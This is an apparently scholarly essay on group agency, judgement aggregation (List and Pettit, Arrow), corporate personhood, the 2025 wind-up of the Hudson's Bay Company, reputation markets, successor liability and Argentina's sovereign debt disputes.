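List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a whole family of voting rules, including majority voting, has this problem. They consider a group that must judge some linked claims, including *P*, *Q*, "both *P* and *Q*" and "not both". Each member accepts either a claim or its denial, never both, and accepts whatever follows from the other claims they accept. The group's judgements should meet the same standard.

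List and Pettit then place three conditions on the rule that turns the members' judgements into the group's. It must work for any combination of views that such members might hold (universal domain). It must give the same result if the members swap views, so that nobody's opinion has special weight (anonymity). And it must settle every claim in the same way, based only on who accepts it (systematicity). They prove that no rule can satisfy all three and always give the group consistent and complete judgements.

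The first two columns of the workers' table are enough to show why. Anonymity and systematicity mean that the group's answer can depend only on how many people accept a claim. Two workers accept that the danger is serious (A and C), two accept that the device works (B and C), and two accept that these are not both true (A and B). Since each claim has two supporters, the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both", so it must accept "both". But "both" implies that the danger is serious, which it has also rejected.

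The proof extends to larger groups. With an odd number of members, we can add people in pairs, one who accepts both *P* and *Q* and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so all three still have equal support. With an even number, half the members may accept "both" while the other half accept "not both", and the rule then has to treat a claim and its denial alike. The proof does not depend on the members being human, so it also applies to AI models that vote.

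This rules out a guarantee of consistency, but a particular group may go for years without contradicting itself. Majority voting avoids contradictions, for example, if the members can stand in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgements match hers. The three workers cannot form such a line, because whoever stands in the middle rejects a premise that both neighbours accept.

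### Is a legislature a "they" or an "it"?

In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet found a similar problem with preferences. Suppose one legislator prefers policy A to B and B to C, a second prefers B to C and C to A, and a third prefers C to A and A to B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The legislature's preferences are circular, as Ann's were for coffee, tea and cocoa, although none of its members has circular preferences.

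If the legislators vote sincerely on two policies at a time, the result depends on the order of the votes. When A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. When B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. The policy left out of the first vote always wins. Law & Liberty's *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review?* explains that this worried the political scientists William Riker and Barry Weingast because whoever sets the order, such as a majority leader, can choose the policy.

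The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no voting rule can do all of these: accept any rankings from the voters, always produce a complete and transitive ranking for the group, put one option above another whenever every voter does, compare two options using only the voters' rankings of those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator. Arrow proved only that any institution with certain reasonable democratic features would produce inconsistent policies for some combinations of preferences, which its actual members may not have. Pyne's conclusion in *Arrow's Theorem and Democratic Political Practice*, that any such institution will produce inconsistent policies, is therefore slightly too strong.

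The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle concluded in 1992 that Congress is a "they", not an "it", so it makes no sense to ask what Congress intended by a law. He knew that legislatures are usually fairly stable, and Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* notes that he had first become widely known for showing how institutions such as committees can produce this stability. But if the stability comes from the rules, it is poor evidence of a shared intention, just as the efficiency of Gode and Sunder's auction was poor evidence about its traders.

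Many lawyers share Shepsle's doubt. Manning's *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015) finds it in schools of legal thought that otherwise disagree about how to read statutes. Easterbrook's *Ways of Criticizing the Court* used Arrow's theorem to defend the US Supreme Court, arguing that critics cannot demand consistent decisions without asking the Court to give up its essential nature.

Others think the mathematics cannot support these conclusions. *Lost in Translation* argues that some of them rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as that legislators know everything and have unlimited resources for changing the law. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* objects that Congress plainly makes decisions, and that looking for its intent means looking for the meaning of those decisions rather than for a state of mind. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees with Shepsle that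 legislative intent is a fiction, but argues that this is because Congress does not delegate decisions the way a corporation does. On this account, legislative intent would be a fiction even if members' intentions were easy to add up.

Doerfler's diagnosis fits the workers better than Shepsle's does. The workers' votes conflict as badly as any legislature's, but the workers could solve the problem in an afternoon by agreeing on a procedure.

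### How a group can make up its mind

List and Pettit point out that a group can escape their theorem by giving up one of its conditions. The workers might vote only on the three premises and derive the conclusion from the results. All three premises would pass, and the company would buy the device even though every worker wanted to keep the pay rise. This gives up systematicity, because the company no longer settles every question in the same way.

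They could also set an order and let earlier answers bind later ones, but then the order decides the result, as with the three legislators. If they vote on the pay rise after all the other questions, they again have to give it up. If they vote on the danger, then the device, then the pay rise, and leave the question of whether they could bear the loss until last, they keep the rise. That commits the company to the view that the loss would be unbearable, even though two of the three workers think they could bear it.

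Appointing a head means giving up anonymity. If B's judgements count as the company's, the company holds that the danger is not serious, and the workers keep their pay rise. A milder version lets the head step in only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit see something like this in business corporations, whose directors have the authority to keep the company's positions consistent but may face a shareholder revolt.

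A group could instead require more than a bare majority. Suppose the workers, who have four questions to settle, adopt an answer only if more than three-quarters of them vote for it. Fewer than a quarter then reject each adopted answer. Even if different people reject each of the four answers, they add up to less than the whole group, so at least one member accepts every answer. Her judgements are consistent, so the group's are too. However, the group will often have no answer. With only three workers, more than three-quarters means all of them, so the company would keep the pay rise but have no opinion about the danger, the device or the loss, and could not explain its decision.

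### A judgement that no member holds

Pettit argues that a group which keeps its judgements consistent and acts on them is an agent in its own right. Suppose the workers decide by voting on each premise. The chair can then announce that the company intends to give up the pay rise, at a moment when no worker intends this or thinks it right. The workers intend to do their part only afterwards, because of the company's decision.

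The example is a problem for the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held in the 1970s that attributing a belief to a group is an indirect way of attributing it to its members. To say that the working class is determined to resist a law, for instance, is to say that most workers are. But we can't mean this when we say that the company has decided to give up the rise, since all of its members are against it. Michael Bratman's account of shared intention does not fit the example either. On his view, two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it, partly because the other does, and both know this. Friends who move a piano together meet these conditions, but the workers do not, because none of them wants what they have committed themselves to.

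Pettit goes further and calls such groups persons, because we can hold them to what they have said. If a political party calls for lower taxes and more spending on everything, we can fairly accuse it of contradicting itself, because it has a way of making its opinions fit together. A poll may find that the public wants both too, but the same accusation would be unfair because the public has no way of reconciling its opinions. Pettit admits that groups are persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They feel nothing, have no perception or memory of their own, and form judgements only about matters that concern their purpose.

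List and Pettit claim that a group's judgements are not reducible to its members' judgements, but Pettit accepts that the members' judgements, together with their willingness to follow a certain procedure, completely fix what the group judges. Anyone with the workers' table and the rule could work out the company's decision. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) criticises List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* on this point. It argues that facts about a group are not necessarily hard to reduce to facts about its members, even when few members share the group's belief and it depends on their views about other questions.

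That seems right, but the company could still be an agent. An engineer could work out a chess computer's next move from its program, but the human opponent in Dennett's example would still do better to assume that the computer wanted to win. The workers' company passes a similar test. Someone who asked each worker about the pay rise would expect the company to keep the pay rise, while someone who knew which premises the company had accepted, and that it stuck to them, would correctly expect it to buy the device.

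### Peter French and the organisation chart

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, that companies act intentionally. His case relied on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, which consists of a chain of authority that determines who may decide what and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Such rules might require, for example, that the board vote on the decision and that it fit company policy.

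Suppose three directors vote to build a factory in Ohio. One votes for it because her brother owns the land, another because he wants to live there, and the third because she wants the meeting to end. If they followed the rules, and the company has a policy of expanding in the Midwest, then on French's view the company is building the factory in order to expand, although none of the directors voted for that reason.

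French contrasted such organisations with collections of people, such as a crowd at a bus stop. He later used the same idea to criticise the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* (2010), which allowed corporations to spend freely on political speech. Justice Antonin Scalia had described corporate speech as the speech of many individuals who let their leaders speak for them. French replied that a company's statements need not express the opinions of its staff or shareholders.

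Critics complained that real companies seldom make decisions the way their organisation charts suggest. The workers' vote also shows that rules for identifying a company's decisions do not ensure that those decisions are consistent. A board could follow the rules and still resolve on Monday to expand in the Midwest and on Tuesday to sell every site there. Pettit solves this problem by requiring consistency, because a group that keeps reversing its decisions cannot pursue any purpose for long.

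### "Only individuals act"

Many economists reject this way of thinking. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) write that "the firm is not an individual". They describe most organisations, including universities, cities and states, as legal fictions that link contracts between individuals. A firm has contracts with its staff, suppliers, lenders and customers, who all want different things. Its behaviour results from their bargaining, much as the price of wheat results from trading, and people seldom mistake the wheat market for a person with intentions.

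Gindis (2020), in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, traces this view partly to a conference invitation. The organiser wanted a provocative lecture in the spirit of Milton Friedman, who had argued that the business of business is to make profits. While preparing it, Jensen and Meckling decided that they could not honestly describe firms as maximising profits, because the people in a firm have their own aims. In Jensen's words, "firms don't act, only individuals act". The definition also had a political use. When campaigners such as Ralph Nader demanded that corporations accept social responsibilities, Jensen and Meckling answered that any cost imposed on a corporation really falls on people.

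They were right about the costs. But if a court fined the workers' company, the workers would end up paying whether or not the company was an agent, so who pays doesn't show who acted.

The comparison with a market is a better argument, since random traders can produce an orderly market that nobody would call an agent. But a market has no plan, so nobody has to reconcile a fall in the price of wheat on Monday with a rise on Tuesday. The workers' company has a procedure for reconciling its decisions, which it needs because it cannot spend the same money on both the device and the pay rise.

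Jensen and Meckling also write of contracts between the firm and the people who deal with it, which makes the firm a party to contracts as well as a nexus of them. Gindis (2009) objects that theories like theirs either deny that the firm exists or reduce it to its parts. This is a good reason to take the firm seriously as a legal person, but that isn't enough to make it an agent, since a shell company is also a legal person and does nothing. According to Gindis, Jensen wrote in 1983 that treating a firm as a single profit-maximiser is a "convenient abstraction" for some questions, such as how its output responds to prices. That is enough to make the firm an agent in Ross's sense, which requires only that an economist can usefully assign it a utility function.

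A company can act only if some person does something. Suppose C signs the order for the safety device. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch and alerts a prowler, and these are two descriptions of a single act. C's signing the order and the company's buying the device may likewise be one event. C signs because it is C's job. The company buys the device because it judges that the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. These can't be C's reasons, because C thinks the loss is unbearable. So even if every act of a company is also some individual's act, the individual's reasons may not explain why the company did it.

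C could still refuse to sign. Pettit accepts that individuals come first in this respect, since the members always have to decide whether to act for the group or for themselves.

They also have to decide whether to vote honestly. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, points out that people who care more about a conclusion than about the premises have a reason to misreport what they think. Worker A could save the pay rise by denying that the danger is serious. That premise would then fail by two votes to one, and the company would record a judgement that two of its three members believe is false. B and C could do much the same. In *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023), Moen argues that we can see this manoeuvring only if we stop treating the group as an agent and look at how its members interact.

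This weakens the case from prediction. Anyone who relied on the members' honest opinions about the premises would wrongly expect the company to buy the device. But although A's manoeuvre explains how the company came to have its official judgement, that judgement may still explain what the company does next. Having decided that the danger is not serious, it may turn down a cheaper device the following year, or tell an insurer that the workshop is safe, perhaps after A has left. If the workers instead rigged their votes on the premises every time to get whatever they wanted that day, the company's record of judgements would explain nothing that their own wishes did not, and there would be no reason to count the company as an agent in addition to the three of them.

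## The Hudson's Bay Company from 1670 to 2025

On 2 May 1670, Charles II of England chartered a company of investors and gave it a monopoly on trade in all the lands whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay. These lands cover more than a third of modern Canada, and the Indigenous peoples who lived there had no say. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hudson's Bay Company*, the company traded furs for most of its history. It merged with its main rival in 1821, gave up its territory to Canada in 1870 and opened its first department store in 1881. At various times it also printed banknotes and produced oil. When it ran out of money in 2025, it had 9,364 employees and 80 Hudson's Bay stores.

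The Hudson's Bay Company had to keep its decisions consistent, as did the company whose workers voted on a safety device. It also had to remain responsible for promises made by people who had died, in businesses it had left. It did so for 355 years, and its break-up raises the question of what had lasted that long.

### The break-up

The company asked an Ontario court for protection from its creditors on 7 March 2025. In an affidavit included in its lawyers' *Responding Motion Record of the Applicants* (Stikeman Elliott, 2026), the company's finance chief blamed online competition, the pandemic and the spread of remote work, which had emptied the city centres where its largest stores were. All the stores had closed by 1 June.

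Canadian Tire, another retailer, bought the company's name and trademarks for C$30 million (The Canadian Press, *Hudson's Bay changes name to Rupert Legacy after selling IP to Canadian*). The deal included the coat of arms and the coloured stripes of the company's wool blankets, according to Canadian Tire's lawyers, Norton Rose Fulbright (2025). It also required the company to stop using its own name. The company and its subsidiaries first took names beginning with "Rupert Legacy", after Prince Rupert, the first governor. A spokesperson told The Canadian Press that these were placeholders (*Hudson's Bay and subsidiaries change names to numbered companies*). Since 12 August 2025, the company has been named 1242939 B.C. Unlimited Liability Company.

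It also tried to sell a group of store leases to a new tenant, but the landlords objected. According to Fasken's *Retail Therapy Denied* (2025), the court refused to make the landlords accept a tenant they had not chosen, even though the sale would have raised money for creditors.

Two of Canada's richest families, the Thomsons and the Westons, bought the royal charter for $18 million, according to Global News' *$18-million sale of HBC charter to Thomsons, Westons approved by court* (2025). The sale closed on 19 December 2025, and the families immediately gave the charter to the Archives of Manitoba and three museums.

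By July 2026, art auctions had brought in another $9.9 million and the winding-up was nearly complete, according to the *Seventeenth Report of the Monitor* (2026) by Alvarez & Marsal, the court-appointed monitor. The company had $15.9 million in cash and still owed one group of lenders $29.5 million. The main remaining dispute was over who should get the surplus in its pension fund.

### Which piece was the company?

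In law, the numbered company is the Hudson's Bay Company under another name. It still owes the old debts and owns whatever property remains. In 2026 a man who says he descends from one of its fur-trade employees asked the court for $30 million for land that he believes his family lost in what is now Winnipeg. His claim was against the numbered company, not Canadian Tire or the museums. Stikeman Elliott replied in the *Factum of the Applicants* (2026) that his documents showed at most that the employee had worked for the company. The company's historical records are now in a public archive, so the lawyers relied on an archivist in Manitoba to interpret the old ledgers.

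The company's legal link to 1670 runs through several mergers and changes of governing law. It moved from English to Canadian law in 1970. In February 2014 it merged with some of its subsidiaries, including Zellers, a discount chain it had bought in 1978. Pillon (2026) reproduces the merger certificate, which gives the merged company a new corporation number, in *Affidavit of Elizabeth Pillon*. She was correcting another affidavit for the company, which had dated the merger to 1981. OpenNWT's *Rupert Legacy Holdings Company ULC* lists a further merger in 2015. In March 2020 the company moved from federal law to the law of British Columbia, according to the Canadian trademark office (CIPO) record *HBC Rewards Collection Logo*.

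Under Canadian law, companies that merge continue as one company, with the property and debts of each. The Hudson's Bay Company was therefore still bound by all its promises after it got its new number. But by the same rule, the numbered company is also a continuation of Zellers. The two were separate companies before they merged, so they can't both be identical to the company that resulted. This reverses Parfit's imaginary operation, in which one person becomes two. Legal continuation seems to depend on something looser than identity, namely who has taken over which property and debts.

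On a theory based on psychological continuity, the company would survive through overlapping chains of people, plans and records. It had these for centuries, because each generation of clerks and managers trained the next. The clerks of 1670 had no direct link to the staff of 2025, but that is no more of a problem than the general's having forgotten his boyhood flogging. By February 2026, however, only eight employees were left. The chains did not continue elsewhere either, since Canadian Tire received only the company's stripes design and the landlords got back empty buildings. In Parfit's case, each brother received enough of the brain to support a whole mental life. On this view the company probably ended in the summer of 2025, though there may be no exact day when it did.

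Philosophers such as Eric Olson, who think a person is a living animal, might find the legal answer more natural, because a registered legal entity is the closest thing a company has to a body. The Hudson's Bay Company's legal entity still existed after the company had lost nearly everything else.

The charter is another candidate. Alvarez & Marsal's *Gift Agreement* (2025), the contract for donating the charter, describes it as establishing the company. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a person could not have had different parents, and one might similarly hold that nothing could be this company unless it began with this royal grant. That would distinguish it from any other company with the same name, but it wouldn't help to choose between the pieces, since all of them trace back to the grant. The grant is also distinct from the parchment, since the museums that own the parchment did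 not acquire the company's debts.

The charter also set out how the company would make decisions, through a governor, a deputy and a committee of seven. Peter French thought that such rules make a collection of people a corporation. But the 2014 merger documents provide for between three and 15 directors and place no restriction on what business the company may do. If the company could not survive without its original rules, it had ended long before the stores closed. More plausibly, a company can survive a change of rules if it makes the change in a way the old rules, or the law behind them, allow. That would explain why nobody treated the company as having ended in 2014.

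Whether the numbered company is still an agent is a different question from whether it is still the same legal person. In July 2026 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Transition Order* (2026) authorised the monitor to use the directors' powers and to exclude everyone else, including the company, from any matter in which the monitor used them. The order left the company in possession of its property. Whether or not a firm can have a will, the aim of running shops no longer explains anything this one does. It is becoming much like a shell company, paying lenders, answering lawsuits and negotiating over pensions because the court and its creditors require it to.

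### Why separate property makes promises worth more

The legal entity matters most to the company's creditors. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that the main contribution of company law is asset partitioning. Entity shielding protects the firm's assets from the owners' personal creditors, and owner shielding, usually called limited liability, protects the owners' assets from the firm's creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman later found that asset partitioning was incomplete in the Roman peculium.

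Suppose Nora owns a shop with goods worth 100, and the shop owes a supplier 80. She also has a house worth 100 and owes a bank 150. If both creditors share everything she has, there is 200 to cover debts of 230, so each gets 87% of what they are owed. With entity shielding, the supplier gets paid from the shop's goods first, and the bank gets the house and what is left of the shop's goods.

| | Supplier, owed 80 | Bank, owed 150 |
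|---|---|---|
| Creditors share everything | 70 | 130 |
| Shop's creditors have first claim on the shop | 80 | 120 |

The supplier gains only what the bank loses, and a bank that foresees this will charge Nora more. The advantage is that the supplier no longer has to know about her mortgage. This advantage is much greater for a company with hundreds of shareholders, whose private debts no supplier could realistically check.

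In a full company, the owners and their creditors also cannot withdraw the firm's capital at will. A shareholder who wants to leave has to find someone to buy the shares. Without this rule, the Hudson's Bay Company might not have survived. After French forces captured most of its trading posts in the late seventeenth century, it paid no dividends for more than 20 years. In an ordinary partnership, any disappointed investor might have forced a sale of the ships and remaining forts.

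Limited liability can also make a firm's promises more reliable, even though it keeps creditors from claiming the owners' personal wealth. Suppose Nora's shop has goods worth 60 and owes its supplier 80. With limited liability, the supplier loses 20, even if Nora has plenty of money in the bank. But limited liability also helps the shop attract investors. If each of them could lose everything they owned, the rich would be reluctant to join, and would want to keep an eye on the other owners and the till. The supplier would also have to worry whenever a rich owner sold out to a poor one. If investors can lose only what they put in, many more will be willing to invest, and it matters much less who they are. Another 40 of capital would bring the shop's assets to 100, enough to pay the supplier in full.

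Limited liability puts the owners' personal wealth out of creditors' reach, so it strengthens a firm's promises only if it brings in enough capital to make up for that loss. Hansmann and Kraakman regarded entity shielding, which protects the firm's assets from the owners' personal creditors, as the law's more important contribution. A shop owner can ask each supplier to agree not to pursue her house. But to protect the shop by contract, she would need the agreement of everyone who might ever lend to her personally, and she would be tempted to leave someone out.

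By the end, the Hudson's Bay Company had given up some of this separation. It was an unlimited liability company under British Columbia law, so its shareholders had to cover any debts it could not pay when it was liquidated. This may mean little in practice, because a shareholder can be another company with few assets, and several holding companies sought protection from creditors alongside this one. Between 2020 and 2024 the company also shared its owners and its main loans with Saks, an American department store group. Its finance chief's affidavit describes the two as "a single credit group", although most suppliers dealt with each separately. A supplier who looked only at the Canadian stores could have missed a claim against the company that arose from the American ones.

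Asset partitioning also does not protect one of a firm's creditors from another. Four days after the sale of the charter closed, the money went to secured lenders, who had arranged to be paid first. The company had also promised long-term disability benefits to about 157 former employees. They stood to lose these benefits, and kept some protection only because the court approved a special programme in February 2026.

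### A name that owners can sell

Many promises are too small or too vague to be worth taking to court. Someone who orders a blanket by post relies on the seller to send a good one. A seller who expects to be in business for decades has a reason to send one, but a seller about to retire may not. The economist David Kreps showed in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) how a firm can solve this problem even if none of its owners stays long.

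Suppose each owner runs the firm for a year and faces one customer. If the customer doesn't trust the owner, there is no sale and both get 0. If the customer trusts the owner and the owner sends a good blanket, both get 10. If the owner sends a bad one, the owner gets 15 and the customer loses 5. An owner who gains nothing from the firm's later years would send the bad blanket, so a sensible customer would not buy.

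Now suppose the owner trades under a name that she can sell at the end of the year, and customers trust the name only if nobody has ever cheated under it. Let *P* be the price of an unspoiled name, and let *d* be the value today of getting 1 at the end of the year. The owner compares

honouring the customer's trust: 10 + *dP*

cheating: 15 + 0

She is honest as long as *dP*, today's value of the sale, is at least 5, which is what she could gain by cheating once.

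The next owner must also be willing to pay for the name. He would have no customers without it, and if he buys it he earns 10 and can later sell it, so he will pay up to 10 + *dP*. If the price stays the same from year to year, it can't be higher than 10/(1 − *d*). When *d* is 0.9, any price from about 5.6 to 100 works. At a price of 50, for example, an honest owner gets 10 + 45 = 55, and one who cheats gets 15.

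Both conditions can hold whenever *d* is at least 1/3. A single owner who lived forever would need the same *d* to stay honest, since being honest every year would be worth 10/(1 − *d*) to her and cheating would be worth 15. In Kreps's model, a series of owners who each care about only one year can therefore be as trustworthy as an immortal one. They don't need to share memories or care about each other, as long as each can sell the name to the next.

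The price of the name depends on what people expect. If everyone thinks the name will be worthless next year, it is worthless now, and nobody has a reason to protect it. The name also can't have a known last owner. She would have nobody to sell it to, so she would cheat, and customers would avoid her. Nobody would then pay to become the last owner, so the owner before her would have no buyer and would cheat too, and so on back to the first. Clara's resolve failed in the same way once she knew which tax form would be the last.

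An insolvent firm comes close to having a last owner, even if somebody wants to buy its name. Canadian Tire paid $30 million for the name, but shareholders get paid only after creditors, and the lenders had still not been repaid in full more than a year later. Kreps's condition depends on how much of the price the seller keeps. Once owners expect to keep none of it, the value of the name no longer gives them a reason to honour customers' trust, however much a buyer will pay.

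### When customers do not notice the sale

In Kreps's model, customers trust a name no matter who owns it. Steven Tadelis, in *What's in a Name?* (1999), considered owners who differ in ability and customers who cannot see that a name has changed owners.

Suppose a good job is worth 100 to a customer and a bad one is worth nothing. Able owners do a good job 80% of the time, and others do so 20% of the time. Half of all newcomers are able, so customers will pay a newcomer 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50. After a firm does one good job, the chance that its owner is able rises to 80%, and customers will pay 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. A newcomer who secretly buys that firm's name can therefore charge 68 instead of 50.

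If customers know that such sales happen, and half of the names with one good job on record now belong to random newcomers, they will pay only 59, the average of 68 and 50. The name still adds 9 to the price because some of the original owners have kept theirs. If customers could see every sale, they could ignore the record of any name that had changed hands and pay its new owner 50, the same as any other newcomer, so the name would be worth nothing to a buyer.

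Tadelis proved that, in his model, able people cannot be the only buyers of good names, even though they are better at keeping them good. If customers believed that only able people bought good names, a good name would be so valuable that less able people would want one too, especially as they would struggle to earn one themselves. Some customers will therefore pay for a reputation that the new owner does not deserve. But hidden sales also have a benefit. In a 2002 paper, Tadelis added effort to the model and found that the chance to sell a name can give owners near retirement as much reason to work hard as owners who are just starting. The market for names also survives when everybody knows that it will end, unlike Kreps's chain of owners.

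Investors bought control of the Hudson's Bay Company in 1979, 2006 and 2008, and a shopper might not have noticed, since the sign over the door and most of the staff stayed the same. The sale of its brand to Canadian Tire was public, and anyone who buys a striped blanket there can see that it is a different shop. Customers have more trouble spotting a change when a familiar name has new people, or a new AI model, behind it. American courts generally refuse to protect a trademark that someone has bought without the goodwill of the business behind it, partly because customers may be misled. Canadian law is more permissive about such sales.

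### Leaving the debts behind

A firm that can sell its name and property separately from its debts can use a sale to escape old promises. When two companies merge, the combined company automatically takes on their debts. When one company buys another's assets, the general rule in North America is that the seller keeps its debts. This is usually reasonable, because the seller can use the sale price to pay them. But people whose claims arise later may go unpaid, because the seller may have already paid out the money and closed.

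American courts make the buyer of a company's assets liable as a successor in four situations: the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the sale was really a merger, the buyer is merely the seller under a new name, or the purpose was to defraud creditors. To decide whether the buyer is merely the seller under a new name, courts commonly ask whether it has the same owners and directors. A buyer with new owners can keep the seller's factory, staff and products and still escape liability. Courts that use this test are closer to asking who benefits from escaping the debts than whether the firm is still the same one.

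The California Supreme Court went further in *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977). Herbert Ray had fallen from a defective ladder made by a company that had since sold its business and dissolved. The buyer used the same name, factory and designs and sold to the same customers. The court held that Ray could sue the buyer, partly because it was benefiting from the old firm's reputation and should bear the burdens that came with it. The rule fits Kreps's model well, since it makes a name worth less if its former owner sold dangerous ladders. Most other states have rejected it, and their courts often object that it makes a firm pay for something it didn't do and could discourage people from buying struggling businesses.

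A firm can also split itself. In 2021 a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson that faced tens of thousands of claims over its talcum powder used a Texas law to divide in two. One new company received the business, and the other, LTL Management, received the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy two days later. Asset partitioning normally helps creditors by setting property aside for them, but here it would have limited the talc claimants to a company with no real business. However, the group had promised LTL about $61 billion to pay claims, and in 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the bankruptcy dismissed because a company with that much support was not in financial distress. Two later attempts to settle the claims through bankruptcy also failed.

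The sale of the Hudson's Bay name was different, because the company was plainly insolvent and a court supervised the process. A court can separate a name from old debts, as the trademark office's entry for one of the company's logos shows. A related partnership had owned the logo since 2021, and lenders had registered claims against the logo. On 25 June 2025 it passed to Canadian Tire, and a court order removed a registered claim the same day. The charter also passed to its buyers free of all claims. A former employee with an unpaid claim has to pursue the numbered company, which has neither the name nor the charter, and can be paid only after its secured lenders.

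## Argentina and its creditors

When the Hudson's Bay Company ran out of money, a Canadian court could approve the sale of its name and oversee the payment of its creditors, but no bankruptcy court can wind up a country. In December 2001, during an economic collapse, an interim government in Buenos Aires stopped paying bonds with a face value of $81.8 billion. Argentina spent much of the next 25 years fighting its creditors, under presidents who agreed about very little. Its history is a good test of whether an agent can bind itself when nobody above it will enforce its promises, and whether one government can bind the next.

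According to *Argentina's Defaulted Sovereign Debt*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, Argentina negotiated for three years, gave up, and made a take-it-or-leave-it offer in January 2005. Creditors swapped $62.3 billion of the old bonds for $35.2 billion of new ones. *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"* (Cruces and Samples, 2016) puts the creditors' loss at 73%, about twice the average for countries that renegotiated their debts between 1978 and 2010.

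To encourage bondholders to accept, the Argentine Congress passed the Lock Law, which forbade the government to reopen the exchange or offer anybody better terms. Congress suspended the law less than five years later so that the government could make a second offer, on slightly worse terms. That exchange, in 2010, replaced another $12.4 billion, bringing the total to 91% of the defaulted bonds. The rest belonged to "holdouts", creditors who had refused both offers. Some were hedge funds that had bought the bonds cheaply to sue for the full amount.

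### The ship and the injunction

The hedge funds won their lawsuits in New York, whose law governed their bonds, but they had trouble collecting. Creditors cannot legally seize embassies, warships or most central bank reserves. In October 2012 a fund called NML Capital persuaded a court in Ghana to detain the *Libertad*, a three-masted training ship of the Argentine navy. The judge reasoned that Argentina had given up its immunity in the bond contracts. In December the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ghana to release the ship because warships are immune, and it sailed home.

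A clause in the holdouts' bonds worked better. In it, Argentina had promised that its payments on those bonds would rank at least equally with payments on its other foreign debts. In 2012 Judge Thomas Griesa in New York ruled that Argentina was breaking this promise by paying the owners of the new bonds and ignoring the holdouts. He ordered that whenever Argentina paid the new bonds, it also had to pay the holdouts who had sued the full amount it owed them, about $1.3 billion. Griesa had no power over the Argentine treasury, but he could forbid banks to pass on its payments. In June 2014 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal. The government still sent the next interest payment on the new bonds to its bank in New York, but the bank held the money and Argentina defaulted on them.

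According to The Express Tribune's *Argentina pays 'vulture funds' to end debt saga*, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner refused to settle, arguing that paying the funds in full would be unfair to the majority who had accepted less. Settling also carried a legal risk, because the new bonds entitled their owners to any better terms that Argentina voluntarily offered the holdouts before the end of 2014. Yet Argentina had also promised the holdouts equal treatment. Kirchner still did not pay them after the new bondholders' entitlement expired.

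Mauricio Macri, who won the 2015 election, reached a deal in less than three months. It would pay the main holdouts $4.653 billion, according to Fortune's *Argentina Has Finally Settled Its 14-Year Debt Battle* (2016). Congress repealed the Lock Law, and in April 2016 Argentina sold $16 billion of bonds to pay for the settlements, its first sale on global markets in 15 years (Jones Day, *Sovereign Debt Update*, 2016).

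Guzman and Stiglitz (2016) called the outcome terrible news for other countries with debt crises. If holding out pays well, fewer creditors will accept the next country's offer. Cruces and Samples estimated that buyers of the seven Argentine bonds with the most holdouts would have multiplied their money eightfold on average if they had obtained judgments in 2008. Many newer bonds therefore include clauses that let a large majority of owners impose a deal on the rest. Martín Guzmán relied on such clauses himself as economy minister in 2020, after Argentina had defaulted again. That deal replaced 99% of about $65 billion in bonds.

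### Why a state would repay

Most countries repay most of their debts, even though their creditors can seize little. Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz gave the classic explanation in *Debt with Potential Repudiation* (1981). A country's income rises and falls with its harvests and export prices, so it gains from borrowing in bad years and repaying in good ones. A country that defaults loses this benefit for good if nobody will lend to it again.

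Suppose a country owes 10 this year, and being able to borrow is worth *b* to it in every later year. If it values each year's benefits at 0.9 times those of the year before, continued access to credit is worth

0.9*b* + 0.9²*b* + 0.9³*b* + … = 9*b*

It repays if 9*b* is at least 10, so *b* must be at least 1.11.

A government that may soon lose office could value future credit less. Suppose it cares only about the years when it is in power, and has a 60% chance of surviving each one. Its yearly discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so future credit is worth only about 1.17*b* to it, and it will repay only if *b* is at least 8.5. In David Kreps's model, a firm's short-term owners resisted a similar temptation because they could sell the firm's good name, but a president can't sell the country's credit to her successor.

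Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, proved that even a patient country would not repay merely to keep its access to loans. If good and bad harvests alternate, a country might borrow 100 in each bad year and repay 110 in the good year that follows. Suppose that one good year it doesn't repay, but puts 100 in a Swiss bank at the same 10% interest and spends the other 10. In the next bad year, it withdraws 110 instead of borrowing 100. The year after that, it deposits 100 instead of repaying 110. It is now 10 better off every year than if it had kept borrowing and repaying, and it never needs another loan. A lender who foresees this won't lend in the first place.

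Their proof also covers unpredictable harvests, because the defaulter can buy insurance abroad, paying in advance. It assumes that the country's savings are safe and that foreign banks keep their word. The country's ability to default therefore depends on courts elsewhere enforcing other people's promises. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to such countries depends on direct penalties, such as seizing their assets or obstructing their trade. They also suggested that defaulters have trouble borrowing because creditors might seize their money abroad, rather than because lenders distrust them.

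Argentina's return to the market fits that suggestion. Griesa's order had hindered any new bond sales by Argentina in New York. Within weeks of the settlement, investors lent Argentina $16 billion despite its having one of the worst repayment records in the world, and in 2017 they bought its 100-year bonds. But they may have taken the settlement and the change of president as a sign that Argentina would behave differently.

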